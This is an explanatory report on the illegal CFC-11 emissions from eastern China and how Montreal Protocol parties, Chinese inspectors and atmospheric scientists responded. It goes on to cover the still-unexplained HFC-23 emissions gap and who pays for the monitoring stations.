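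EIA also estimated the amount of CFC-11, at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2017. Feng described this figure as production, while Caixin described it as emissions. Emissions is more likely, because EIA compared its estimate directly with the rise that atmospheric scientists had found. EIA extrapolated from what the companies told it to the wider industry, so its estimate is not an independent check on the scientists' number.

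The New York Times had published its own investigation, by Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain, in June 2018. The article, which also appeared in Pulse Kenya as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, drew on interviews, official documents, online advertisements and EIA's early findings on eight factories in four provinces. The newspaper did not report how many firms it approached. The article centred on Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, said he had chosen the cheaper foaming agent and that nobody had checked. During the interview, four officials came in and ordered the factory to close. Other small manufacturers in the town said they had used CFC-11 until recently.

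The documents may be the most important part of the newspaper's work, because they came from the Chinese state. A Shandong environment office wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11, and Shao Changying, an environment official in the province, reported in 2017 that foam makers were still using large volumes of it. A court verdict described a plant that made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months before the authorities shut it in 2012. Caixin, apparently writing about the same plant, dated the production to between November 2011 and October 2012. For 2012, governments together reported only about 300 tonnes of production worldwide, so unless the plant made nearly all its CFC-11 in the last weeks of 2011, much of its output was missing from their reports.

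The reporters also found a motive that fits the timing. Many foam makers had switched from CFC-11 to HCFC-141b, a less harmful substitute that the Montreal Protocol is also phasing out. According to the scientists' account in Dialogue Earth, supplies of such substitutes were first restricted in 2013, the year the new emissions began. Shao wrote that the rising price of HCFC-141b had encouraged some foam makers to go back to CFC-11. Demand for insulation was also growing because the government wanted buildings to waste less energy.

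The findings did not establish how much of the global rise came from these factories. David Sherry, a British expert on ozone chemicals, told the newspaper that the rise was very large to have appeared so suddenly. UN Environment (2018) called for decisive action against illegal production and for more research into other causes.

### How China replied

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment did not answer the New York Times's questions and said it was preparing a response. At a meeting of the parties' working group that July, its delegates reported inspections, sampling and tests, and said they were following up EIA's leads, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018). They told EIA that they could not confirm its calculations. China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance* reports that later that month the ministry's spokesman, Liu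 Youbin, promised to punish any company that made, sold or used the gas. In August the ministry announced a nationwide inspection and conceded that illegal production was hard to uncover because companies concealed it, according to Euronews (2018).

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London then wrote to the Guardian with early results. Officials had investigated 19 foam companies and found that 12 were not using CFCs and one was using CFC-11, with six cases still open, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. EIA had received 18 admissions in 21 replies. Either figure could mislead, because companies may have boasted to the people posing as buyers for EIA, and staff at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they were warned of inspections and hid their materials.

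After Rigby and his co-authors published their findings, the Chinese government began disputing the numbers. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reported a statement from a centre within the ministry, and Liu repeated the ministry's objections at a briefing the following week. Zhao and Zhou (2019), in *China Denies Role in Increased Emissions of Banned Ozone-Depleting Gas*, noted that Liu gave no details of the "relatively major uncertainty" that some experts had found in the method.

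The centre argued that inspectors had checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at only ten. That result is hard to dismiss, but the inspections followed months of publicity, and the emissions in question dated from 2014 to 2017. Unregistered workshops were also unlikely to be on any list the inspectors used. A refrigeration expert had told Chinese officials in 2017 that illegal producers often had no registration or even a name, and that some moved regularly.

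The centre also cited calculations by the Chinese polyurethane industry's association. In these calculations, foam output from 2011 to 2017 matched the consumption of legal foaming agents, which implied that little CFC-11 was used. This bottom-up estimate has the same weakness as the hypothetical report with a hidden plant, because it leaves out any workshop that reports neither its foam nor its foaming agent.

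Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who advises policymakers, raised a more serious objection by asking who could be using so much illegal gas, and where. Caixin calculated that if a tenth of the CFC-11 used by foam makers escapes, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require about 70,000 tonnes of use, which is more than China's annual production quota for HCFC-141b, the legal alternative. An illegal market bigger than the legal one does seem implausible, but the estimate depends on the assumed escape rate. If small workshops lost a third of their gas, 21,000 tonnes would be enough, and leaks from the plants that made it would lower the figure further. Even if Hu's doubts about the market are right, they do not explain why the spikes at Gosan and Hateruma grew.

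Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly 50 per cent. The scientists' own margin was similar, at 3 Gg on an estimate of 7 Gg, or 43 per cent. But the error could equally mean that emissions had risen by 10 Gg, and even a rise of 4 Gg would be a serious breach. Rigby replied that a rise below the scientists' range would be very difficult to reconcile with the measurements. In its statement, the government's centre welcomed long-term measurements by foreign scientists and announced plans for a Chinese network.

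### What each kind of evidence contributed

Atmospheric measurements showed how much CFC-11 was being emitted, which neither EIA nor the New York Times could measure. EIA and the newspaper concentrated on China because it had the world's largest foam industry and had once made nearly all of eastern Asia's CFC-11, so their findings could not rule out similar cheating in neighbouring countries. Rigby and colleagues used the atmospheric measurements to check for this and found no sign of it within range of the stations.

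The fieldwork greatly strengthened the case that the bank of CFC-11 in old foam could not explain the emissions, because companies were offering new CFC-11 for sale and their recent products contained it. Interviews and documents also showed why companies had gone back to the gas, which air samples could not. Another government now had a named country and corroboration from several sources, enough to write to the Secretariat under the non-compliance procedure.

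None of this evidence shows that the national officials who compiled China's reports knew about the missing production. Some provincial officials knew that companies were making CFC-11 illegally, and had written about it in Chinese before the foreign scientists published. But under the treaty, national governments report totals, and provincial offices have no duty to send their findings to the secretariat in Nairobi.

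## What did governments do after the finding was published?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol commissioned studies and asked one another for information, but they did not blame a country in either of their decisions on CFC-11. The Chinese government sent inspectors to foam makers, demolished illegal plants and began to monitor the factories that supply the main raw material for CFC-11. In 2019 global emissions fell steeply, to about their level before the rise. These efforts overlapped, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

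### The first meeting, in July 2018

The parties' working group, which prepares decisions for the annual Meeting of the Parties, met in Vienna two months after the finding was published. More than 140 national delegations attended, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 July 2018* (2018) describes what two panels told them. Members of the Scientific Assessment Panel warned that if emissions stayed at their 2014–2016 level, the ozone layer would recover nine years late worldwide and 30 years late over Antarctica. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel said it had known that at least one trading website was advertising CFC-11 for foam in China and the Middle East, but did not know whether the offers were genuine.

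The United States proposed a draft decision that 60 parties supported. Samoa's delegate said that small island states' efforts would be wasted if the large producing countries did not comply. Japan's delegate said it might be difficult to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the current level if developing countries were still producing the gas.

On the last day, China's delegate said preliminary inspections did not support EIA's claims about Chinese foam makers, and that China would not tolerate accusations based on "weak data". The US delegate, who had earlier said the evidence pointed to East Asia, thanked China for its report and called the emissions a broad issue relevant to all parties.

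### Two decisions that named no country

In November 2018 the Meeting of the Parties adopted the working group's draft with few changes, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* shows. The parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to report on the emissions and the models' assumptions, with a final report due in 2020. They asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to report on possible sources of the gas, including new production and old banks, with a final report due in 2019. According to Dialogue Earth, that panel had concluded in 2018 that unreported manufacturing was the most likely explanation, but had not said who was responsible.

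The parties also asked every government to enforce the phase-out and tell the Secretariat about possible deviations. The Secretariat had to write an overview of how the treaty and the Multilateral Fund check compliance. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that including the Fund could lead to financial penalties, or extra help for countries that struggled to comply.

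By the following November, Rigby and colleagues had traced much of the rise to eastern China. According to EIA (2019), some negotiators wanted to review the treaty's institutions and look ahead, while others wanted to concentrate on accountability and unanswered questions about the illegal production.

The parties agreed to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat as *Decision XXXI/3*. Seven of its nine paragraphs are addressed to governments, using the verbs "request", "remind", "encourage" and "invite". The most pointed paragraph asks any party that learns it exceeded its CFC-11 limit to describe the circumstances to the Secretariat without undue delay. Another reminds parties to correct their past reports when they find new data. The parties therefore still relied on self-reporting to establish who had broken the rules.

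Two of the new requests addressed weaknesses that the case had exposed. The parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for ways to report signs of unexpected emissions to them before scientists were sure. They asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel whether the emissions could be linked to production of carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the two chemicals used to make CFC-11.

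### Did the Implementation Committee open a case?

The Implementation Committee appears never to have opened a case against China over CFC-11. Neither decision names China or finds any party in non-compliance. The 2019 decision mentions the Committee only because of a general paper on possible ways of dealing with illegal production and trade, which was annexed to the report of the Committee's 63rd meeting. The Committee could have discussed China without recommending anything, and the decisions would not show it, but a formal finding of non-compliance would have required a decision by the Meeting of the Parties.

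Many delegates thought it inappropriate to focus the response on one party because systemic causes, such as the low price of CFC-11 and a black market in it, might be responsible, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Vienna. Several developed countries, which had paid to help others phase out CFCs, saw compliance and enforcement as the main issue. In 2019, negotiators were still discussing whether "impugning parties" was constructive, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2019*.

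A case was also harder to start because the missing production was not in any country's figures. The treaty does not count gas destroyed by an approved method, so the CFC-11 that Chinese inspectors seized would have added nothing to China's total if the authorities destroyed it that way. Only gas that the plants had already sold would have put China over its limit, and somebody would have had to estimate the amount. Another government could have made a submission against China, but none seems to have done so.

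Since then the parties' decisions have concentrated on exchanging information about illegal trade and on gaps in atmospheric monitoring, according to EIA (2025).

### What Chinese inspectors found

The fullest official account is UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Chinese government wrote for the November 2019 meeting. The Secretariat circulated it as received, so its figures are again self-reported.

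| Illegal plant | Date | Carbon tetrachloride found (tonnes) | CFC-11 found (tonnes) | Suspects, by October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, behind a seafood workshop | July 2018 | 145 | None listed | One had surrendered, one was on the run |
| Mengzhou, Henan, in an idle factory | July 2018 | 32.6 | 29.9 | Five were on bail awaiting trial |
| Bo'ai County, Henan, in an idle resin workshop | May 2019 | About 70 | 13 | Police had arrested two and were seeking two |

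The report lists no convictions for these three plants. The inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and enough carbon tetrachloride to make roughly 220 tonnes more, which is less than 4 per cent of the 7,000-tonne rise in eastern China's yearly emissions. Inspectors find only what is in stock on the day of a raid, so the plants' annual output could have been much larger. But even the plant in the earlier court verdict, which made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months, would have accounted for only a small part of the rise.

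Inspectors also looked for companies using CFC-11. In the 2018 campaign they visited 1,172 companies and tested products from 394. Laboratory retests confirmed illegal use at six companies, which paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan each. In the summer of 2019 inspectors visited another 656 companies in 11 provinces, tested products from 322 and sent samples from 37 for laboratory retesting. The two campaigns' results are not comparable because the second targeted the provinces of most concern and its results were still preliminary.

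The controls on carbon tetrachloride may matter more in the long run. A factory needs about 1.1 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride to make each tonne of CFC-11, and only 16 Chinese companies generated it as a by-product. Watching 16 known companies is much easier than watching thousands of foam workshops. The ministry ordered the 16 companies to install automatic production meters, which seven had done by the end of September 2019. From June it also kept supervisors at all 16, sending 320 people in two-week rotations.

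Other measures dealt with gaps in local enforcement. The ministry bought portable detectors for the provinces and built six testing laboratories. Ten manufacturers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline offering 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production. The government also began revising its ozone regulations to raise the fines.

### Emissions fell in 2019

Scientists from the NOAA and AGAGE networks published estimates in 2021 showing that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 Gg a year. The average for 2008–2012, after the same correction for winds, was 56 ± 10 Gg a year. As with the earlier rise, the size of the change is more certain than the totals.

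The signs that had raised the alarm later reversed. By early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1 per cent a year, faster than either network had recorded in any year since the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres narrowed from 2.9 to 2.1 p.p.t. in NOAA's measurements. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 still rose and fell with other industrial gases in autumn 2018, but not in autumn 2019.

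A second group used measurements from the Gosan and Hateruma stations to estimate that eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg of CFC-11 in 2019. This was 10 ± 3 Gg less than the 2014–2017 average and slightly below the 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall in emissions. The rest of the fall may have occurred in other countries or in parts of China where the two stations cannot detect emissions.

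A return to the old level does not prove that all illegal production had stopped, because leaks from the bank should have been smaller by then. The scientists estimated that 2019 emissions were still 2 to 24 Gg above the level they expected from the bank alone. Some of the excess would have come from foam recently made with illegal CFC-11.

### What remains in the foam

Industry estimates put the loss of CFC-11 at 4 to 10 per cent during chemical production and 17 to 50 per cent during foam blowing, or about 20 to 55 per cent in total. The rest stays in the foam. A rough calculation, assuming 20 Gg a year of extra emissions for six years, shows how much depends on the loss rate.

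| | 20 per cent escapes | 55 per cent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra emissions (Gg a year) | 20 | 20 |
| Production needed (Gg a year) | 100 | 36 |
| Left in foam (Gg a year) | 80 | 16 |
| Added to the bank in six years (Gg) | 480 | About 100 |

Allowing for a range of extra emissions, the scientists estimated that unreported production was 25 to 100 Gg a year worldwide between 2013 and 2018. They estimated that this added 90 to 725 Gg to the bank, of which up to 112 Gg may be in eastern China. A later assessment widened the range for the global bank to 146 to 1,320 Gg, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024). The top of that range is close to some earlier estimates of the entire bank. Three years after the finding, EIA (2021) complained that the size of the bank and the scale of the emissions were still unknown.

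The damage to the ozone layer should be small. Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that the extra emissions up to that point would not have a major impact on the layer's recovery, though they were less sure about future leaks from the bank. If the reductions last, the illegal CFC-11 will add less than 60 p.p.t. of chlorine to the atmosphere, under 2.5 per cent of the amount from other gases. If continued production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, they would have added about 300 p.p.t. by 2100. The projections delegates heard in 2018, of delays of nine and 30 years, assumed that high emissions would continue, but emissions have since fallen.

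### What caused the fall?

The pandemic did not cause the fall in CFC-11 emissions, because they were back to their earlier level before the end of 2019. The parties' formal decisions are also unlikely to have started it. China's nationwide inspections began in August 2018, three months before the first decision, and the second came after most of the fall had happened. Diplomacy could still have had an effect through the Vienna meeting in July 2018 or private talks between governments.

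Exposure fits the dates better. EIA says it gave the Chinese government its information several weeks before publishing it. Delegates in Vienna heard that inspectors had found nothing to support EIA's claims, but China's later report dates the first two demolitions to the same month. Either officials learned more within days, or they did not tell the meeting everything. Climate Home News put the raids in August, which would fit the first explanation.

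Part of the decline in CFC-11 production may have come before the finding became public in May 2018. Factories that make CFC-11 can also release carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Because foam makers may use CFC-11 some time after a plant makes it, this pattern suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. Shandong officials had been writing about illegal production since 2016, and local enforcement may have closed some plants. Changes in the price or supply of legal foaming agents could also have reduced production.

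However, global emissions were still about 70 Gg in 2018 and fell the year after the nationwide inspections. The scientists who measured the fall thought that stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, was the probable cause. Most plausibly, publicity turned scattered local policing into a national campaign, which deterred many more producers and foam makers than it caught. That would explain the small seizures, because a workshop owner could stop buying CFC-11 without meeting an inspector.

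### Did China need help or a threat?

Political scientists have long disagreed about why governments keep treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial view, which holds that governments mostly intend to comply. When they fail, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time. In their view, sanctions are costly and seldom used, and it works better to make each country's conduct visible, ask for explanations and offer help.

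George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defended the enforcement view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is generally high, but thought this was largely because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. The further a treaty requires a government to depart from what it would otherwise do, the more the government can gain by cheating, and the larger the threatened penalty has to be.

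The parties handled CFC-11 much as Chayes and Chayes would have advised. They asked for studies and explanations, they suspended no party's rights, and emissions fell. China's purchase of detectors and laboratories also suggests that local officials had lacked the means to find the gas. But the rule was clear, since the limit was zero, and China had already received money from the Multilateral Fund to phase out CFCs. The treaty's own reporting also did not reveal the violation.

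The enforcement view explains the timing of the cheating well, since complying with the ban cost more once legal substitutes were scarcer. It explains the recovery less well, because no international penalty followed. Its defenders could answer that the threat of a penalty was enough. Japan had linked its payments to the Fund with continued production, and China risked its reputation in a treaty it presents as a success.

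Both theories are mainly about governments, but the known violators were companies breaking Chinese law. They faced demolition, fines and arrests, so penalties probably did matter inside China, even though the other parties imposed none on the Chinese government. It is unclear why Beijing had not used these penalties more forcefully before. If it could not find the plants, the managerial explanation is better. If it knew enough to look for them but gave the problem little priority until foreigners complained, then pressure led it to act, as the enforcement view would predict.

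Two plants were demolished within about two months of the finding, which suggests that officials had paid too little attention before. The small quantities found in the raids suggest that the plants were also hard to find. Production and sales records from the illegal plants could show when they stopped operating and whether officials had visited them before 2018, but inspectors found no production records at the Liaoning site.

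## What has outside monitoring failed to resolve, and who pays for it?

Global emissions of CFC-11 fell steeply in 2019. In the same year, emissions of HFC-23, another gas covered by the Montreal Protocol, reached the highest level recorded, even though the main producing countries had reported destroying most of the gas. Atmospheric scientists published this mismatch between reports and measurements in 2020, and it was still unexplained when the parties' annual meeting in Kigali ended in November 2026. A few wealthy governments pay for most of the monitoring stations that produced both findings, and large parts of the world have no stations.

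### Why factories release HFC-23

HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Chemical plants make HCFC-22 by treating chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in each molecule with fluorine. In a few molecules it replaces all three, producing HFC-23. A plant typically makes two or three tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Hardly anyone wants to buy the gas, so the operator either captures and burns it or vents it.

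HFC-23 does not harm ozone, but the treaty counts each tonne as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than 200 years. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs into the treaty. In it, the parties agreed to destroy, "to the extent practicable", the HFC-23 from plants that make HCFC-22, and to report what they emit. China and India, which make most of the world's HCFC-22, joined the amendment in 2021.

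Phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant will not end the problem, because manufacturers also use it as feedstock for fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick coatings. The treaty does not limit feedstock. Technical experts told delegates in July 2026 that the growth in ozone-depleting feedstocks since 2020 had come mainly from HCFCs such as HCFC-22, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

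### How the measurements diverged from the reports

China and India began programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions from 2015. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, the AGAGE network's measurements showed that emissions rose to 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018, more than in any earlier year.

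The method scientists used to estimate CFC-11 emissions works better for HFC-23. One p.p.t. of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12 Gg. In 2018 the concentration was about 31 p.p.t. and rising by 1.1 to 1.2 p.p.t. a year, so the amount in the atmosphere was growing by 14 or 15 Gg a year. The atmosphere destroyed less than 2 Gg that year. Adding the growth and the loss gives emissions of 15 to 17 Gg. An error of a fifth in the gas's lifetime would change that total by only about 0.3 Gg, whereas the lifetime was the largest uncertainty in the CFC-11 estimate.

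Gaps between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions are also harder to explain innocently. Old products contain almost none of the gas, so leaks from them can't be mistaken for new emissions. Governments report HFC-23 emissions directly, so scientists can compare those figures with emissions estimated from measurements.

Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated that HFC-23 emissions peaked at 17.3 ± 0.8 Gg in 2019 and fell to 14.0 ± 0.9 Gg in 2023. In 2025 the Scientific Assessment Panel and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel put the gap between estimated and reported emissions at 9.6 to 13.3 Gg, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from that year's meeting in Nairobi. That gap has the same warming effect as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the Netherlands emits in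 a year.

Gosan, the Korean station that helped to locate the CFC-11 emissions, also detects HFC-23. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) used its readings in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* to estimate that emissions from eastern China grew from 5.0 ± 0.4 Gg in 2008 to 9.5 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019. From 2015 to 2019, the region accounted for about 47 per cent of the global mismatch. Roughly half of the mismatch therefore came from elsewhere, possibly including parts of China whose emissions Gosan cannot detect.

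### Hidden factories or open vents?

Stanley and colleagues suggested that either the plants had not made all the cuts that governments reported, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without declaring it.

Undeclared production is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 generates two or three tonnes of HFC-23, so a gap of 9.6 to 13.3 Gg would require between 320 and 665 Gg of undeclared HCFC-22 a year, compared with declared world output of roughly 1,000 Gg. An illegal industry a third to two-thirds the size of the legal one would need customers and raw materials on a scale that would be hard to hide. The declared plants must generate some 20 to 30 Gg of HFC-23 a year, so they could account for the whole gap by venting about half of it. Park and colleagues also thought the known plants were the more likely source.

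A plant can do much better than that. *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (Rust, Vollmer and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements at a factory in the Netherlands. The researchers released a known amount of a tracer gas at the site and measured the tracer and HFC-23 downwind. Because the two gases dilute in the same way, the ratio of their concentrations gives the factory's emissions. The factory's HFC-23 emissions were only about 0.2 per cent of its HCFC-22 output. This method could settle the question plant by plant, but it needs people and equipment close to the plant, and the Ozone Secretariat has no inspectors to send.

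The loss of carbon credits may have given plants a motive to stop destroying HFC-23, though nobody has confirmed this. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let rich countries meet climate targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, HCFC-22 plants earned credits for destroying the gas. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel noted in 2025 that the market for these credits had ended in 2015, the year the figures began to diverge, but stressed that any link was speculative. It had found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. Without income from the credits, an operator would still have had to pay for the incinerator, a position similar to that of the foam makers when legal substitutes for CFC-11 became scarcer. The cases differ because the Chinese government had its own programme for cutting HFC-23 after 2015, so the loss of the credits does not by itself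 show that plants stopped burning the gas.

The two cases compare as follows.

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Production for foam | By-product of making HCFC-22 |
| Old stock that could be leaking | Large and poorly known | Almost none |
| Do governments report emissions? | No | Yes |
| Rule | No production after 2010 | Destroy "to the extent practicable" |
| Unexplained emissions (Gg a year) | 13 ± 5, the rise after 2012 | 9.6 to 13.3, the gap in 2025 |
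| What investigators found on the ground | Illegal plants, sellers and foam containing the gas | No published evidence of a particular source |
| Position in late 2026 | Emissions fell in 2019 | Gap unexplained |

Campaigners could pose as buyers to find CFC-11, and inspectors could test foam for it. These investigations filled the gaps in the atmospheric evidence. Investigators have much less to work with for HFC-23, because nobody sells the gas that plants vent, and the HCFC-22 a plant makes is the same whether the plant vents its HFC-23 or burns it.

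The rule is also vaguer than the one for CFC-11, because a government can argue about what was practicable, whereas a tonne of undeclared CFC-11 was a plain breach. The rule did not bind China and India before 2021, so the earlier gap may be evidence of poor figures but not of a treaty breach. EIA, which exposed the foam makers, says in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* that emissions above the reported level raise concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment.

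### The dispute over naming eastern China

In 2023, the parties first asked the two panels for reports on HFC-23. In 2024, they asked for updates and, according to NRDC, a US environmental group, encouraged "relevant" countries to look into why emissions were under-reported. The panels reported in 2025 that their main conclusions had not changed.

At the Nairobi meeting that November, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland proposed another round of updates. Some delegates asked what purpose repeating the same request would serve. Others replied that the gap was far larger than the uncertainties the panels acknowledged.

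One delegation then proposed asking the panels for more detail on the mismatch in eastern China since about 2015, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Delegates argued over whether a decision should single out one region, and the next day they dropped the reference to eastern China. They also deleted a proposal to urge the Multilateral Fund to pay for cuts in HFC-23 in developing countries.

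The reference to eastern China described a measured discrepancy without accusing any government, and it was the most specific lead the panels had. Without it, the parties asked two groups of experts to explain a global total. There is still a reasonable objection to naming eastern China, which is one of the few big chemical-producing regions with a good station downwind. A decision that named it would single out the region scientists can observe best and leave out those that could account for the other half of the gap.

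In the text they adopted, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties requested "additional analysis of the discrepancy", a description of data sources and their gaps, and information on how governments estimate their emissions. They invited parties with HCFC-22 plants to explain their methods voluntarily by the end of February 2026. They also invited "relevant" parties to report how much HFC-23 their plants generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and to examine their own emissions "as appropriate". As with CFC-11, the parties asked the governments whose figures were in doubt to check those figures.

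### What the parties agreed in Kigali

The panels' update in Kigali showed that the gap remained. According to the Ozone Secretariat's account of the meeting, the parties encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric observations, again voluntarily, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. This was the fourth year in a row they had asked for studies of HFC-23.

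The parties could not agree on new monitoring stations or on how to strengthen licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade, even through optional tools. A proposal discussed in July would have had the Secretariat publish the names of parties that missed the reporting deadline. India's delegate said this could be seen as punitive, and many others agreed that help should come first. The treaty's formal decisions already name late reporters, so the list would have added little, and the resistance to it suggests how sensitive governments have become about any further scrutiny.

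The response to HFC-23 has been slow partly because enforcement requires continuous supervision. Chinese inspectors could demolish an illegal CFC-11 workshop at no cost to the wider economy, but HCFC-22 plants are large, legal suppliers to other industries, and inspectors have to make sure they run their incinerators all year. Some of that supervision may have contributed to the fall in emissions between 2019 and 2023, but the fall closed only a small part of the gap.

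### Leaks that nobody has to report

Unexplained emissions can also arise without any false report. The treaty subtracts feedstock from production on the assumption that factories use it all up, but some escapes during production, transport and use. Scientists writing in *Nature Communications* in 2026 estimated that about 3.6 per cent of ozone-depleting feedstock leaks, compared with the 0.5 per cent assumed in earlier estimates.

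In the hypothetical country with the hidden plant, the neighbouring factory used 600 tonnes as feedstock. At a leakage rate of 0.5 per cent, 3 tonnes would escape, and at 3.6 per cent, nearly 22 tonnes would. In either case, the government correctly subtracts 600 tonnes and reports production of 350. Inspectors who checked every invoice would confirm the report without detecting the leak. An atmospheric scientist who measured the larger leak could easily suspect an undeclared factory.

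Governments could narrow this gap by measuring leaks and reporting them, but they have not agreed to. In 2025 some delegates objected that supplying the data would be a burden, and one pointed out that the treaty exempts feedstock. Others said that emissions of some of these gases belonged under the UN climate convention. Delegates deleted paragraphs that would have invited parties to provide any emissions data they already had. The last dispute was over whether to mention halon 1301, a feedstock for the insecticide fipronil whose losses the experts had calculated to be exceptionally high. The group could not agree even on general wording, and the meeting adopted no decision on feedstock.

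When the panels find more gas than governments reported, the cause could be cheating, a poor estimate or a loss that the rules don't cover. Outside measurements reveal the mismatch but do not identify its cause. The same difficulty arose with two other gases. In July 2026, the EU's delegates asked why observed emissions of HCFC-141b, the foam makers' legal alternative to CFC-11, did not match the modelled ones, and the foam experts could suggest only possible reasons. The experts on methyl bromide, a pesticide, asked governments for more accurate data, which they needed to compare the two kinds of estimate at all.

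### Who runs the stations, and where there are none

NOAA, which runs the network that found the CFC-11 emissions, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and Congress funds it each year. AGAGE is a partnership of universities and research institutes. NASA pays for much of AGAGE's core through grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Other governments support stations on their own territory, such as South Korea's at Gosan and Australia's at Cape Grim in Tasmania. Britain pays for measurements at Mace Head on the Irish coast.

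The treaty has no monitoring stations of its own. The parties have relied on these two networks and a few national ones, whose stations scientists mostly placed for other purposes. The stations near industry are mainly in Europe, North America and north-east Asia.

Limited regional monitoring also makes halon emissions harder to trace. In July 2026, experts on fire suppression showed delegates a map of halon emissions that covered only Europe. When asked why, they said the map was an example based on the available data, and that better regional monitoring would let them pinpoint sources elsewhere.

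An advisory committee of scientists has identified ten locations for new stations in five priority regions: southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have told the Secretariat they are interested in hosting one. Mexico's delegate asked whether the committee would look beyond the five regions, and Canada's asked what would happen to the gaps the ten stations would leave. Kenya asked for upgrades to existing sites, such as the one in East Africa.

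The committee's list of essentials for a station includes infrastructure, logistical support, scientists with the skill and interest to run it, a common measurement standard and an agreement to share data. The common standard matters because even NOAA's and AGAGE's CFC-11 records once disagreed.

China is building a large station and a calibration facility. If its scientists share the data and calibrate against the same standards as everyone else, they could measure emissions from western and southern China, which Gosan and Hateruma largely miss. Foreign scientists could also compare the Chinese readings with those from across the sea. But if the government published only selected results, other countries would have another set of national figures to take on trust.

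### What a new station costs

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*, the parties allowed the $100,000 for assessing sites in 2026 "on an exceptional basis", and only with the voluntary participation of the governments concerned. Delegates had argued over whether to describe the money as a stopgap, because they expected a contribution from the EU. They ran short of time on the Friday night and deleted the whole preamble to reach agreement.

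The EU told delegates the following July that it was still mobilising 4.5 million euros for monitoring and hoped to establish at least three more stations. That is roughly 1.5 million euros a station, though the money may also cover several years of running costs or work elsewhere. At that rate, the Secretariat's $100,000 would pay for well under a tenth of one station. The Secretariat has built an online tool to help governments estimate their own costs, but its reserves are too small to pay those costs for them, and it expects its cash to fall below the required minimum by 2031.

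The larger source of money is the Multilateral Fund, whose executive committee opened a funding window for pilot monitoring projects in June 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that the Fund needed $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, including money for HFC-23 and regional monitoring, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). EIA recommended close to the previous $965 million, the Rwandan news outlet KT Press reported in *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The United States and others had argued that the previous sum was much more than developing countries had managed to use.

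Ten stations at 1.5 million euros each would take between 2 and 3 per cent of that package. Monitoring competes for money with factory conversions and training for technicians. A station is also useful only if somebody keeps paying for it for decades, which is why Brazil and China asked for long-term funding. But the sum is small enough that money alone probably did not block a decision in Kigali.

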